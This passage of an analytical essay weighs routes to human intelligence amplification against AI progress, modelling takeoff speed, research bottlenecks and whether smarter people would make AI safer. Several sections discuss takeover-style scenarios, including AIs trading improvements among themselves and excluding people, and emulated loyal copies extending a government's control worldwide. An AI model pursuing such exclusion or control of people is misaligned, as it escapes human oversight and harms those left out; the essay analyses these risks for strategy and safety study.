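Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object that this leaves out most of what a brain does, such as constantly adjusting muscles to keep a person upright. The objection is fair, but it matters less for research, which depends most on deliberate thought. An interface might still help if it fed a process that already runs without deliberate attention, for example by letting someone recall information stored on a computer as if remembering it. Engineers would have to write detailed information into the brain, which they do much less well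 than reading information from it. Implants in the visual cortex can make blind people see patterns of dots, which are far simpler than a theorem.

No experiment has shown that an implanted device makes a healthy researcher more intelligent, so the size of any gain is unknown. The delay depends on how soon surgery becomes safe enough for people who do not need it, and every new device needs years of trials.

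### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain instead of improving it. A laboratory would preserve a brain, slice it very thinly, image every slice with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron and its connections. A computer would then simulate the signals between neurons. If the simulation included everything that mattered, it would think like the original person.

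Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used this wiring to build a simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding when the fly tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 500 million connections. The same year, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons, nearly the number in a mouse's cortex. But they generated much of the wiring from statistics, so their model was not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

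Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. This volume of data is a problem of scale that money and automation could reduce.

A harder problem is that a scan of a dead brain might not contain enough information to simulate it, however sharp the images are. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still cannot reproduce all its behaviour in a computer, because the diagram does not show how strong the connections are, how they change with experience, or how the chemicals around them alter the signals.

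An emulation might also be very expensive to run. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimated that it would take about 10^18 operations a second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, and 10^22 if the electrical behaviour within each neuron matters. A chip in a typical AI cluster performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so emulating one person thinking at normal speed would take 2,500 chips in the first case and 25 million in the second.

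MIRI imagines an emulation running at a million times normal speed, which would do about twelve days of thinking in a second. (The figure in the FAQ is 31 years, which would take a billionfold speedup.) Even on the lower estimate, a single emulation would then need 2.5 billion of today's chips, unless programmers found a way to run it with much less computation.

Once it was running, though, an emulation would improve in the same ways as other software. A project could buy more chips to run it faster, or make a thousand copies of its best emulated researcher without having to raise and educate children. It could also make a small change to one copy, test it for a day, and go back to the saved version if the change did not help. The generation time would fall from 25 years to days or weeks. Bostrom expected improvement to get easier at this stage, because the work would shift from scanning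 tissue to rewriting programs. He expected it to get harder again once the easy changes had run out.

Running a mind faster or making more copies of it is not the same as making it more intelligent. A thousand copies of a good physicist might all make the same mistakes. But if one copy learned a new field, it could be copied too, so the group would not stay identical for long.

### Working with AI tools

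Software outside the head is the only kind of amplification that has changed much in the last few years. Early experiments found large gains on small, well-defined tasks. Peng and colleagues (2023) had programmers write a simple web server, and those with an AI assistant took 56 percent less time. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks such as press releases. ChatGPT cut their time by about 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent.

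The gains were smaller in ordinary jobs. Cui and colleagues (2024) followed almost 5,000 programmers at three companies, who completed 26 percent more tasks when they had an AI assistant. Less experienced programmers tended to gain more, but experienced people matter most for research.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for years, took 246 real tasks from those projects, and decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. When using AI, they spent much of their time writing instructions, waiting, and checking code that was almost right.

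METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, also within a range that included no effect. METR thought both figures were probably too low. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most, or did not take part.

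This makes the method less useful just as the tools get better. The models of late 2026 can do far more of a job alone than the models used in either experiment. Programmers in the first METR study were wrong even about whether AI was helping them, which is a good reason to distrust the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. But even a third of that gain would be more than any controlled experiment has found.

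One objection is that AI improves people's performance only while they are using it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems but scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI were hardly any faster and scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for the rest.

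This need not worry someone who always has the tool. Few scientists could do their work without writing or computers, and people don't think less of a result because its author used them. The objection is more serious if the person no longer adds anything to what the tool can do alone. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs kept improving until the person no longer helped. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

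AI tools therefore amplify a researcher only in work where the researcher still adds something, and each better model leaves less work of that kind. But they take effect far sooner than any other method shown to help much. A new model reaches every user on the day of its release, and its successor follows within months.

The table puts the methods side by side. The delays for technologies that do not exist yet are rough guesses.

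| Route | Likely gain | Delay before it reaches research | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, five to ten embryos | 2 to 7 IQ points, less after losses in IVF | About 22 years or more | 25 to 30 years |
| Selection among hundreds of embryos from lab-grown eggs | 10 to 15 points with current scores | Perhaps 10 years of development, then 22 | 25 to 30 years |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Possibly tens of points; untested | 10 years or more, then 22 | Months per round, but 25 to 30 years for people to improve the method |
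| Editing many genes | Unknown, possibly large | 10 years or more, then 22 | 25 to 30 years |
| Existing drugs | Equivalent to 0 to 3 points while they last | Hours | Years for each new drug |
| Education | 1 to 5 points per extra year, probably less for researchers | Years | Years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | None shown in healthy people | Unknown, probably 10 years or more | Years for each new device |
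| Whole brain emulation | Little at first, then large through speed and copying | Probably decades | Days or weeks once running |
| AI tools | From 19 percent slower to 56 percent less time in experiments; staff report much more | Days | Months |

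## What changes if people and AI are improved at the same time?

How much a project gains from more capable people depends on how much of its research people still do. Suppose amplification makes every human researcher 1.5 times as productive and leaves the AI's output unchanged. Total output then rises by 50 percent if AI does none of the research, 25 percent if it does half, and 5 percent if it does nine tenths.

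This arithmetic assumes that human and AI work add up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly assumes that people and AIs form one pool of labour once an AI can fully replace a human AI researcher. Raising human intelligence is then like hiring more staff, and it makes less difference as the number of AI researchers grows. If the project is also short of chips for experiments, extra labour of either kind helps even less, unless more capable people choose better experiments.

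### Work that only people can do

Adding the contributions of people and AI gives the wrong answer if only people can do some of the work. Suppose a project used to take people 100 days. AI can do nine tenths of it, but a person still has to do the last tenth, such as deciding which results to trust. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project takes at least 10 days, so the maximum speed-up is tenfold. If people become 1.5 times as productive, the last tenth takes 6.7 days, and the maximum speed-up rises to 15-fold.

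| Speed of AI on its nine tenths, compared with ordinary people | Speed-up with ordinary people | Speed-up with amplified people | Gain from amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.0 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.4 | 21% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 13.2 | 44% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 15 | 50% |

When a task has some steps done by people and others by AI, amplifying human intelligence becomes more valuable as AI gets faster, because the human steps take up a growing share of the remaining time. Amplification becomes less valuable as AI gets faster if human and AI work simply add together.

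### Which picture fits?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines both pictures in one model. Research consists of many different tasks, and Tadepalli calls the share of them that AI can do its capability. The amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers, depends on how many chips a company has and how much work each chip does. Human and AI labour add up if the share of tasks that AI can do is at least as large as AI's share of all the labour. If it is smaller, AI labour is concentrated on the tasks it can do, and the amount of human labour limits progress on the rest.

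For example, suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI labour worth another 900. If AI can do 95 percent of the tasks, some of the people work alongside it, and the total is 1,000. Making the people 1.5 times as productive raises it to 1,050, a gain of 5 percent. But if AI can do only half the tasks, the 900 AI researchers must all work on that half. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another, the company gets as much done as 420 ordinary researchers would. The same boost to the people raises this to about 576, a gain of 37 percent. The number of AI researchers a company can run therefore does not show how much its human researchers still matter.

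With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company can do is

human labour × (1 − capability)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily tasks replace one another. If they cannot replace one another at all, σ is 0. With capability at nine tenths, the company can then do at most 10 times as much as its people alone, as in the 100-day example. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which gives a maximum of about 370 times. In both cases the maximum is proportional to human labour, so amplification still raises it by half.

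Tadepalli sets two conditions for an intelligence explosion driven by software. The work each chip does must improve and the share of tasks only people can do must shrink, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Human labour appears in neither condition, so a single improvement in people would speed up research but would not turn a process that was going to fizzle out into an explosion. For that, people would have to keep improving as AI did.

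Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. An explosion requires both to be above 1, which is the case in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. In those cases, the supply of AI labour eventually limits research more than the tasks left to people do, so amplification matters less and less.

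That only weakly favours the additive picture for the later part of a takeoff. Tadepalli infers what AI can do from how long tasks take people, but a ten-minute judgement about which idea to pursue may be harder to automate than a week of programming. Cunningham and colleagues likewise mention a lack of "taste" as a reason people might remain a bottleneck. Anthropic has better data. Its staff have sorted their model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but according to Tadepalli they have published only aggregate results.

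Counting an amplified researcher as one and a half ordinary ones may also be wrong. Tadepalli objects to the standard economic model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model avoids this for research as a whole but still lets quantity replace quality within each task. If amplified people could find ideas that no number of ordinary people would find, the gain could be much larger than 5 percent, even when AI does nine tenths of the work. This advantage would end once AI could find such ideas too.

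### If amplification comes first

If amplification had spread decades before advanced AI, people would still have been doing all the research, and AI research would have received the full benefit of their improvement. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought amplification was probably "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind and engineers could add to it without working out how it functioned. He thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also expected advances in each field to help the other.

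Several of the projects Vinge proposed went ahead. People played chess in teams with computers, carried networked computers around with them, and used the internet to work together on a huge scale. Direct links to the brain have developed much more slowly. Vinge wrote that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, but Neuralink's first patient reached less than a tenth of that. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It may well arrive by 2030, but probably through AI, which he considered a harder route than amplifying human intelligence.

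His reasoning was partly right. Building on what people could already do was easier than designing a mind from nothing, but the developers of language models did this by training on human writing, without connecting anything to a brain. By 2010, Vinge was less hopeful about biology. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he still listed amplification as one of several routes that were developing together, but wrote that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". He thought networks of people and computers could grow further, mainly on the machine side, since there are only a few billion people.

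Earlier human intelligence amplification (HIA) would not have helped all AI research equally. The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes research that needs difficult new ideas from research that scales up methods already known to work. Smarter people would directly speed up the search for new ideas more than the scaling, because scaling also takes money, chips and time. But large projects would gain indirectly, because they could use their money and prestige to hire many of the smarter people.

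If human intelligence were raised first, small groups might find more of the new methods, since they can look for ideas on ordinary computers. This could make takeoff more competitive, because more groups could reach the front. It could also make takeoff more local if one group found a large improvement that no other group had.

It is probably too late for this order of events. AI already does a good deal of AI research, while embryo selection would take more than twenty years to produce its first researchers. *HIA and X-risk part 2* still sees a substantial chance that AI will take long enough for amplified children to grow up, and guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic amplification technically possible within five or ten years. A commenter on the essay put strong amplification about fifty years away, because researchers would want to see a first generation, modified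 cautiously, reach adulthood before trying larger changes. Even on the essay's figures, AI progress would have to slow a lot or be held back by governments for decades. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) suggests that people might have less reason to build such AI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases.

### If both arrive in the same years

Human amplification that arrives during the takeoff has to reach researchers while they still do much of the work if it is to make much difference. Tadepalli estimates that AI can take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At these rates, if half of research still needed people today, about 4 percent would need them a year from now.

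This extrapolation assumes that longer tasks are the only obstacle, and its growth rate comes more from extra computing power than from better software. But even if the true decline took five times as long, it would end before today's embryos started school. Only AI tools, and perhaps drugs, can be available to researchers before then.

Tools stop making people better at a job once AI can do it alone, but until then they could give people more influence over what happens. Vinge wrote in 2010 that people and their near-term enhancements are "in a position to keep up with early events", and perhaps to influence them. That seems reasonable for the stage when AI writes most of the code but people still choose the experiments.

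Amplification could remain useful for longer if AI improved unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a takeoff in which AI gets much better at work whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, but not at other work. People would still have to make the slow, uncertain judgements. If those were 4 percent of the work and nothing could replace them, the maximum speed-up would be 25 times with ordinary people and 37.5 times with people who were 1.5 times as productive.

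### Can AI overtake people who are also improving?

In an online exchange in 2013, one participant argued that AI might never overtake people if amplifying human intelligence turned out to be the easier problem. The standard for "superhuman" would rise, since an AI that could outthink the researchers of 2013 might be unremarkable beside their amplified successors. If those successors could build a better AI sooner than the existing one could improve itself, the AI would never outpace them. The participant added that investors might then consider AI research a poor use of money and prefer amplification.

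Another participant replied that self-improvement starts at a fixed level of ability, somewhere between that of a chimpanzee, which cannot design a better mind, and that of a good human researcher, who perhaps can. Making people smarter would not raise that level. He also expected AI to reach it first because AI might need only better software, while strong amplification of human intelligence needed hardware that was decades away.

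Each participant was right about a different question, and the second was right about when self-improvement can begin. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so the level of ability needed might be below that of a human computer scientist if an AI can try enough designs. In 2013 he guessed that it was well above the automatic program optimisers of the time and significantly below many fast copies of John von Neumann. This argument doesn't depend on how clever the people watching are. But they can affect the date, since they have to improve the AI until it reaches that level.

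The first participant was right that overtaking depends on relative speed, but the speeds are very unequal. Suppose an AI has 1 percent of a person's research ability and doubles it every year. It would overtake people in 6.6 years if they stayed the same. If people became 50 percent more capable every 25 years, it would take only about two months longer. If everyone instead became ten times as capable overnight, it would take 3.3 years longer.

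Even these delays depend on abler people doing nothing to speed up AI. If people are still doing the AI research and immediately become 1.5 times as productive, the AI might double every eight months instead of every twelve. It would have to reach a higher level to overtake them, but it would do so in about 4.8 years instead of 6.6. Amplification could therefore make AI overtake people sooner. The first participant accepted that abler people would develop AI faster, but expected amplification to develop faster still. That would require amplification with a generation time as short as AI's, and no existing biological method has one nearly that short.

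The prediction about investors has also failed so far. Companies have spent far more on AI than on any biological form of amplification, partly because they can sell a new model within months.

### If AI comes first

If AI already does almost all of the research, more capable people add little unless some work still requires them. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs even after AI could replace them at the same cost. For example, if a human had to approve every large experiment, a person who could do this well in half the time would still speed up the whole project.

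AI could also speed up the development of amplification, though it could not make children grow up much faster. Adults would need another method, and Yudkowsky's objection to amplifying them is that brains have no "read-write ports" for installing a new way of thinking.

Yudkowsky compares people in this situation to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. AIs could trade improvements and grow rich together while people stayed where they were. Even if there were a way to improve people, improving another AI would probably bring a better return. He compares improving people to smuggling goods into North Korea to open a shop there, which might be possible, but nobody would choose it as an investment unless they cared about North Koreans. AIs might also leave people out of their agreements, because they could inspect each other's code but not a person's intentions.

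The argument is strong against quickly copying a skill into a brain but weaker against slower kinds of transfer, since people do learn new ways of thinking, such as algebra and statistics, by reading and practising. AIs might also be good teachers. But learning a field takes a person years, and the next improvement in AI might come within weeks. Today's brain interfaces would not change this much, and neither would genetic amplification, because a cleverer child would still have to learn by studying.

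### Human minds as software

Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem by turning people into software. In Tadepalli's terms, a project could then increase its human labour by adding chips, and tasks that only people can do would no longer limit it. Biological people would still face that limit, but minds that began as human would take part in the growth.

Hanson expected this to happen gradually and competitively. In a chapter of his debate volume with Yudkowsky, he imagines dozens of groups trying to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail, and the others learn from their mistakes. When one group succeeds, its nearest competitor is hardly more than a year behind, because only a few approaches are plausible.

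The first emulations are very expensive. The leading group looks for shortcuts and starts selling emulated workers once they cost less than human ones. The income helps the group, but selling reveals information, and customers take months or years to accept the new workers. Another group may find the cheapest method. The world economy then grows much faster, and the leader is perhaps as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution.

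Carl Shulman answered that copying people could produce an unusually united group. A government could scan a few brilliant and loyal experts and run millions of copies of them. It could test the copies' loyalty and regularly restore them from saved versions before their values drifted. If the copies worked a thousand times as fast as ordinary people, they might need only a few months of secrecy to extend the government's control worldwide.

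Hanson doubted that the copies would stay so united. He pointed out that twins fight and that groups with a shared ideology break into factions. He also thought companies would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and would be unlikely to end up with fanatically loyal people. Shulman replied that no American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would leave such a project in private hands.

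Yudkowsky had a different objection to Hanson's future, which he called "more of the same but faster" because an emulation is a human mind running on a computer, not a new kind of mind. He thought that anyone who understood emulations well enough to make them a thousand times as efficient could also make them smarter. Growth would then depend on how well the emulations could redesign themselves, as it does with AI.

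Hanson's argument is stronger if owners want to make money quickly, since they then have to sell, while Shulman's is stronger if a government cares more about control than income. Regularly restoring the copies also weakens Hanson's comparison with twins, because twins live separate lives from birth. However, copies that never kept what they learned would make poor researchers. AI that owes little to brain scanning has arrived before emulations. Emulations would now probably enter an economy where AI already does much of the research, and they would add something only if they could do what other AIs could not.

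### Would amplification make takeoff more local?

The toy model of two projects gives some idea of how amplification short of emulation would affect a lead. The conclusions below are deductions from that model, not forecasts. As before, the leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9, and the follower copies 30 percent of the gap each year.

Suppose people still do all the research, and amplification makes a project's own research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows the initial growth rates.

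| Who has amplification | Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | What happens to the proportional lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 12.3% | Shrinks at first |
| Only the leader | 15% | 12.3% | Grows from the start |
| Only the follower | 10% | 16.8% | Shrinks until the follower overtakes |
| Both, with copying as before | 15% | 16.8% | Shrinks at first, but grows again sooner |
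| Both, with copying 1.5 times as fast | 15% | 18.5% | Follows the same course as with nobody, but faster |

If both projects have amplification but copying stays as slow as before, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls only to about 1.07 and starts rising after about three and a half years. Without amplification, the ratio falls to 1.04 and starts rising in the seventh year. Selling amplification to everyone therefore eventually makes takeoff more local in this model, because it speeds up each project's own research but not copying.

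If copying also becomes 1.5 times as fast, the ratio goes through the same values as without amplification, but in two thirds of the time. The follower is better off only if copying speeds up by more than that. Smarter rivals might manage this, since they could learn more from a published result or a product they had bought. But amplified employees might also protect secrets better, and being smarter does not by itself let rivals hire people faster.

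All these effects shrink as AI takes over the work. If AI does nine tenths of the research and its labour adds to people's, a leader that keeps amplification to itself raises its growth only from 10 to 10.5 percent. The follower still grows at 12.3 percent, so the gap narrows at first. If people remained a bottleneck, however, a private method of amplification could still make takeoff much more local.

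A company could try to keep a new drug or interface to itself, as it might keep an algorithm, but it would have trouble keeping the benefit because a researcher whose intelligence had been amplified could join a rival. Vinge worried in 1993 that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", but he also observed that in the modern world losers often adopt the winners' tricks.

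*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that genetic amplification would be open to everyone, because restricting it seems impractical and unfair. Open access would not ensure that the benefits spread evenly between AI projects. Even if parents all over the world chose amplification, a few rich companies might still hire many of the children once they grew up. The essay also suggests that early users could form a close community and concentrate in one field, possibly AI.

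Amplification could speed up the AI race before it made anyone smarter. According to the essay, AI companies might hurry because they feared that amplified people would replace them or stop their work, and governments might hurry if a rival country kept its amplification programme to itself. An embryo selection programme would take decades to produce researchers, but rivals could increase their spending on AI immediately.

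## Would smarter people make the result safer?

A faster AI race would matter less if smarter people also made AI safer. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed five ways amplification might change the odds of Friendly AI, the institute's term for a superintelligence that is reliably good for people. He wrote the list as quick notes and said he wouldn't be surprised to change his mind about some of them.

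### Muehlhauser's five considerations

Perhaps Friendly AI is so hard that only a large team with IQs above 200 could build it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI with a few more decades, plenty of computing power and some trial and error. In that case, the world would have a chance only if intelligence amplification or brain emulation came first. Muehlhauser doubted this and thought people in the 130 to 170 range could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and did not have to race anyone. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill rather than a lack of IQ.

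Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone. He and Muehlhauser were partly answering different questions, since Muehlhauser asked whether ordinary researchers could find a solution and Yudkowsky doubts that they would recognise one. Researchers who produced one correct design and nine attractive wrong ones would still have to choose the correct one.

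Safety researchers would gain on everyone else if they alone had a method of amplifying intelligence. Muehlhauser thought such a method would be very hard to keep secret. The exception he could imagine was a powerful method with, say, a 10 percent chance of causing cancer. People devoted to safe AI might accept that risk even though most other AI researchers would refuse it. But the method would also attract anyone ambitious enough to take the risk for other reasons.

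Amplification might also make people wiser, so that more of them noticed the danger and responded sensibly. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced that this effect would be large. He did not know whether rationality keeps rising with IQ above about 140, and he cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how rationality and intelligence differ. He also knew too many high-IQ people who would welcome an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given thing. Random noise scores highest on this measure, so such an AI would have a reason to turn the world into noise. In support of the effect, he mentioned evidence that atheism becomes more common above an IQ of 140. When a reader could not find this in the study he had linked to, Muehlhauser replied that the study only showed the most prestigious scientists to be more atheistic than other scientists,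 though he had other reasons to think they also had higher IQs.

Smarter designers might rely more on understanding and less on hardware. Muehlhauser agreed, but thought the effect was too small to change the outcome. Developers have since moved the other way, training huge networks that they only partly understand. An AI built with more understanding and less hardware might be easier for its makers to control, but it might also be harder for others to detect. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that a government can detect a large data centre by its chips, power use and heat, but people can look for new ideas on ordinary computers.

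Muehlhauser gave the most weight to economic growth. Powerful amplification would probably spread widely and speed up science and the economy, and he leaned towards the view that slower growth improves the chance of Friendly AI. His other remarks suggest this was because he considered unfriendly AI strictly the easier problem. He thought people could solve it with computing power and trial and error, both of which growth pays for, while Friendly AI needed time and unusual skill. Growth also seemed to matter most because almost any strong method of amplification would bring it, while the other effects looked doubtful, impractical or small. He disliked this conclusion, and recalled being delighted by some economic news before remembering that, on his own view, it was bad.

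Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and the methods to make it safe are 40 years away. If amplification doubles the speed of all research, the timelines shrink to 10 and 20 years, and dangerous AI still comes first. To reverse the order, amplification would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as AI research. An equal speed-up would still shorten the gap, so a ban would need to last 10 years instead of 20. But if governments still worked at their old pace, they would have only 10 years to agree on the ban.

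### The case for abler people

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that human intelligence amplification would probably lower the risk of extinction from AI. He works on amplification himself and says he had always taken its benefits for granted.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised to expose a bias towards the way things are. He doesn't think making people less intelligent would lower the risk. It would also be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest possible, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

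Anyone who shares Muehlhauser's view of growth could reject the first step, because less intelligent people would take longer to build dangerous AI. The test also treats each level of intelligence as if people had always lived with it. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen answers his own test by saying that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in intelligence could weaken them. This matters little for current embryo selection, which would barely change average intelligence, but more for the gains of 30 to 50 points he has in mind.

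He also expects abundance to make dangerous AI less tempting. Companies promise that superintelligence will cure diseases and make everyone rich, and the risk would be harder to justify if brilliant people were already doing so. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research, and might be kinder to clever children, some of whom he suspects turn to AI after an isolated or unhappy childhood. In a 2025 discussion, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant described a choice between making a "supergenius non-social alien" and making many human geniuses. The prospect of those geniuses might influence people even before any of them grew up.

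Abundance would weaken the public's reasons for wanting superintelligence more than it would weaken the reasons companies and governments have to build it. A company can profit from selling AI even when people's needs are already met, and a government that fears a rival's AI won't stop developing its own just because its citizens are comfortable. The United States is already richer than almost any society in history, yet most of the leading AI laboratories work there.

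Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Running a nuclear reactor also takes more knowledge than melting one down. He thinks superintelligence is especially demanding because a fatal mistake leaves nobody to try again, so researchers must work out the answer by thinking instead of experimenting.

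How much this favours amplification depends on how intelligent people must be to do each kind of work. Suppose building dangerous AI takes people with IQs above 145 and making it safe takes people above 160. If the average rises by 5 points and the spread stays the same, the first group becomes 2.8 times as large and the second 3.9 times. Safety research gains more, but only by a factor of about 1.4, compared with two in the example above. These thresholds are invented, and a higher one for safety research would increase its advantage.

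*HIA and X-risk part 2* also gives reasons why the same brainpower might help safety research less than capabilities research. A new training method can work with many kinds of network, so one idea quickly leads to others, and many teams can test them at once. A safety researcher more often learns that a whole class of solutions fails. Other researchers have to understand why before they can usefully continue, so the work is harder to divide. The most important safety problems may appear only in AIs that are already dangerous, which leaves little to experiment on. The lack of test cases is less of a problem if AI improves gradually, as Christiano expects, because researchers can study milder versions of these failures in weaker systems.

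Benson-Tilsen's remaining argument is about morale. An AI researcher can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology. That would be harder if there were many people who were plainly more capable and better informed, and almost all of them said that nobody should build it. He expects more capable researchers to feel the danger of AI as vividly as people who understand HIV feel the danger of a needle that has just been in someone with the virus. They recoil at once, even though the virus is invisible.

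The argument depends on the smarter people agreeing with one another. Another difficulty is Upton Sinclair's observation that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, have warned publicly about AI since 2023, and the companies have continued developing it. However, a larger group of such critics might have more influence than two, and some researchers have listened to Hinton and Bengio.

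### More people to build it

The strongest objection to amplification is that many of the amplified people would build dangerous AI. If ten talented people now go into developing AI for every one who goes into making it safe, and amplified people choose in the same proportions, amplification adds ten developers for every safety researcher.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that the objection is valid, but replies that a society that steers its smartest people into dangerous work already has a serious problem, one so hard that solving it may take more brainpower. He says the same about the need for better values or stronger social disapproval of AI research. He also doubts the sincerity of some critics, because anyone who believes that society turns ability into harm should be working to change that, and most of them are not.

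The point about sincerity concerns the critics and does not answer their claim. His main reply is better, but it shows only that more brainpower would help with the problem, and the laboratories might still be the first to get it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to expect this. AI companies offer money and status and can deliberately recruit amplified people, while politicians and voters, most of whom would not have been amplified, must think the matter over before regulation can pass.

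He also suggests that smarter leaders of AI companies might be safer, since most of them don't want to die and would see the danger sooner. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* found little evidence that intelligence has this effect. The commenter first estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and that almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Allowing for lower average scores in many countries reduced the estimate, to as little as one million in one version, but the argument still holds. If so many very intelligent people ignore the problem, good strategic judgement may depend mostly on something other than intelligence.

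Benson-Tilsen answered that such judgement probably takes both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. Someone who has those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ, and someone who lacks them can partly compensate by being very clever and working hard. This is plausible, but the benefit would then depend on how common the other traits are, which nobody knows. In *New cause area* (2026), he writes that he thinks amplification helps but is still considering the case against it.

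### Stop AI, then raise intelligence

In a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues against waiting for smarter people. He compares raising human intelligence far beyond its natural range to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Engineers would find it easier to build the aeroplane, because they can't enlarge the bird safely without understanding flight. Likewise, he argues, anyone who could scan a brain into a computer and improve it would already have more computing power, and probably more knowledge of minds, than they needed to build an AI.

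He also thought modest gains would not be enough. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would not improve on the best thinking already available for the problem, and it would be cheaper for a safety project to look for a brilliant person who is already alive. To be useful, amplification would have to make the ablest people smarter than anyone now living, and he feared that biology and regulators would be too slow. He would not adopt a strategy that failed catastrophically if AI came first, though he said he would be pleasantly surprised if amplified people built a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

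He later became much more pessimistic about the safety problem. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. By then he also saw amplification as one of the few possible solutions. He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares now propose that governments stop the development of superintelligence and researchers use the time to raise human intelligence. They explain the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

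Yudkowsky and Soares hope above all for people who know when they are wrong. For centuries alchemists thought they were close to turning lead into gold because they couldn't tell confidence from knowledge. Their mistakes did limited harm, since failed alchemy couldn't destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They also think it is possible to get a hard theory right before the evidence makes the answer unavoidable, because Einstein worked out general relativity from little evidence.

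Isaac Newton was among the ablest people who ever lived, yet he spent decades on alchemy. His case fits the claim that existing geniuses are not good enough at judging their own ideas. But it also suggests that someone can be far better at mathematics than at self-criticism, which gives some reason to doubt that smarter people would judge their ideas better. Nobody has observed people with intelligence beyond today's range, so the expected change in self-criticism is a conjecture.

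Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan can't work while AI development continues. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare amplified people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have kept up with Ford's Model T. The amplified researchers would not need to keep up with a superintelligence, but they would need years or decades to work before one existed. Without a halt, AI comes first, and the objection Yudkowsky raised in 2008 still applies.

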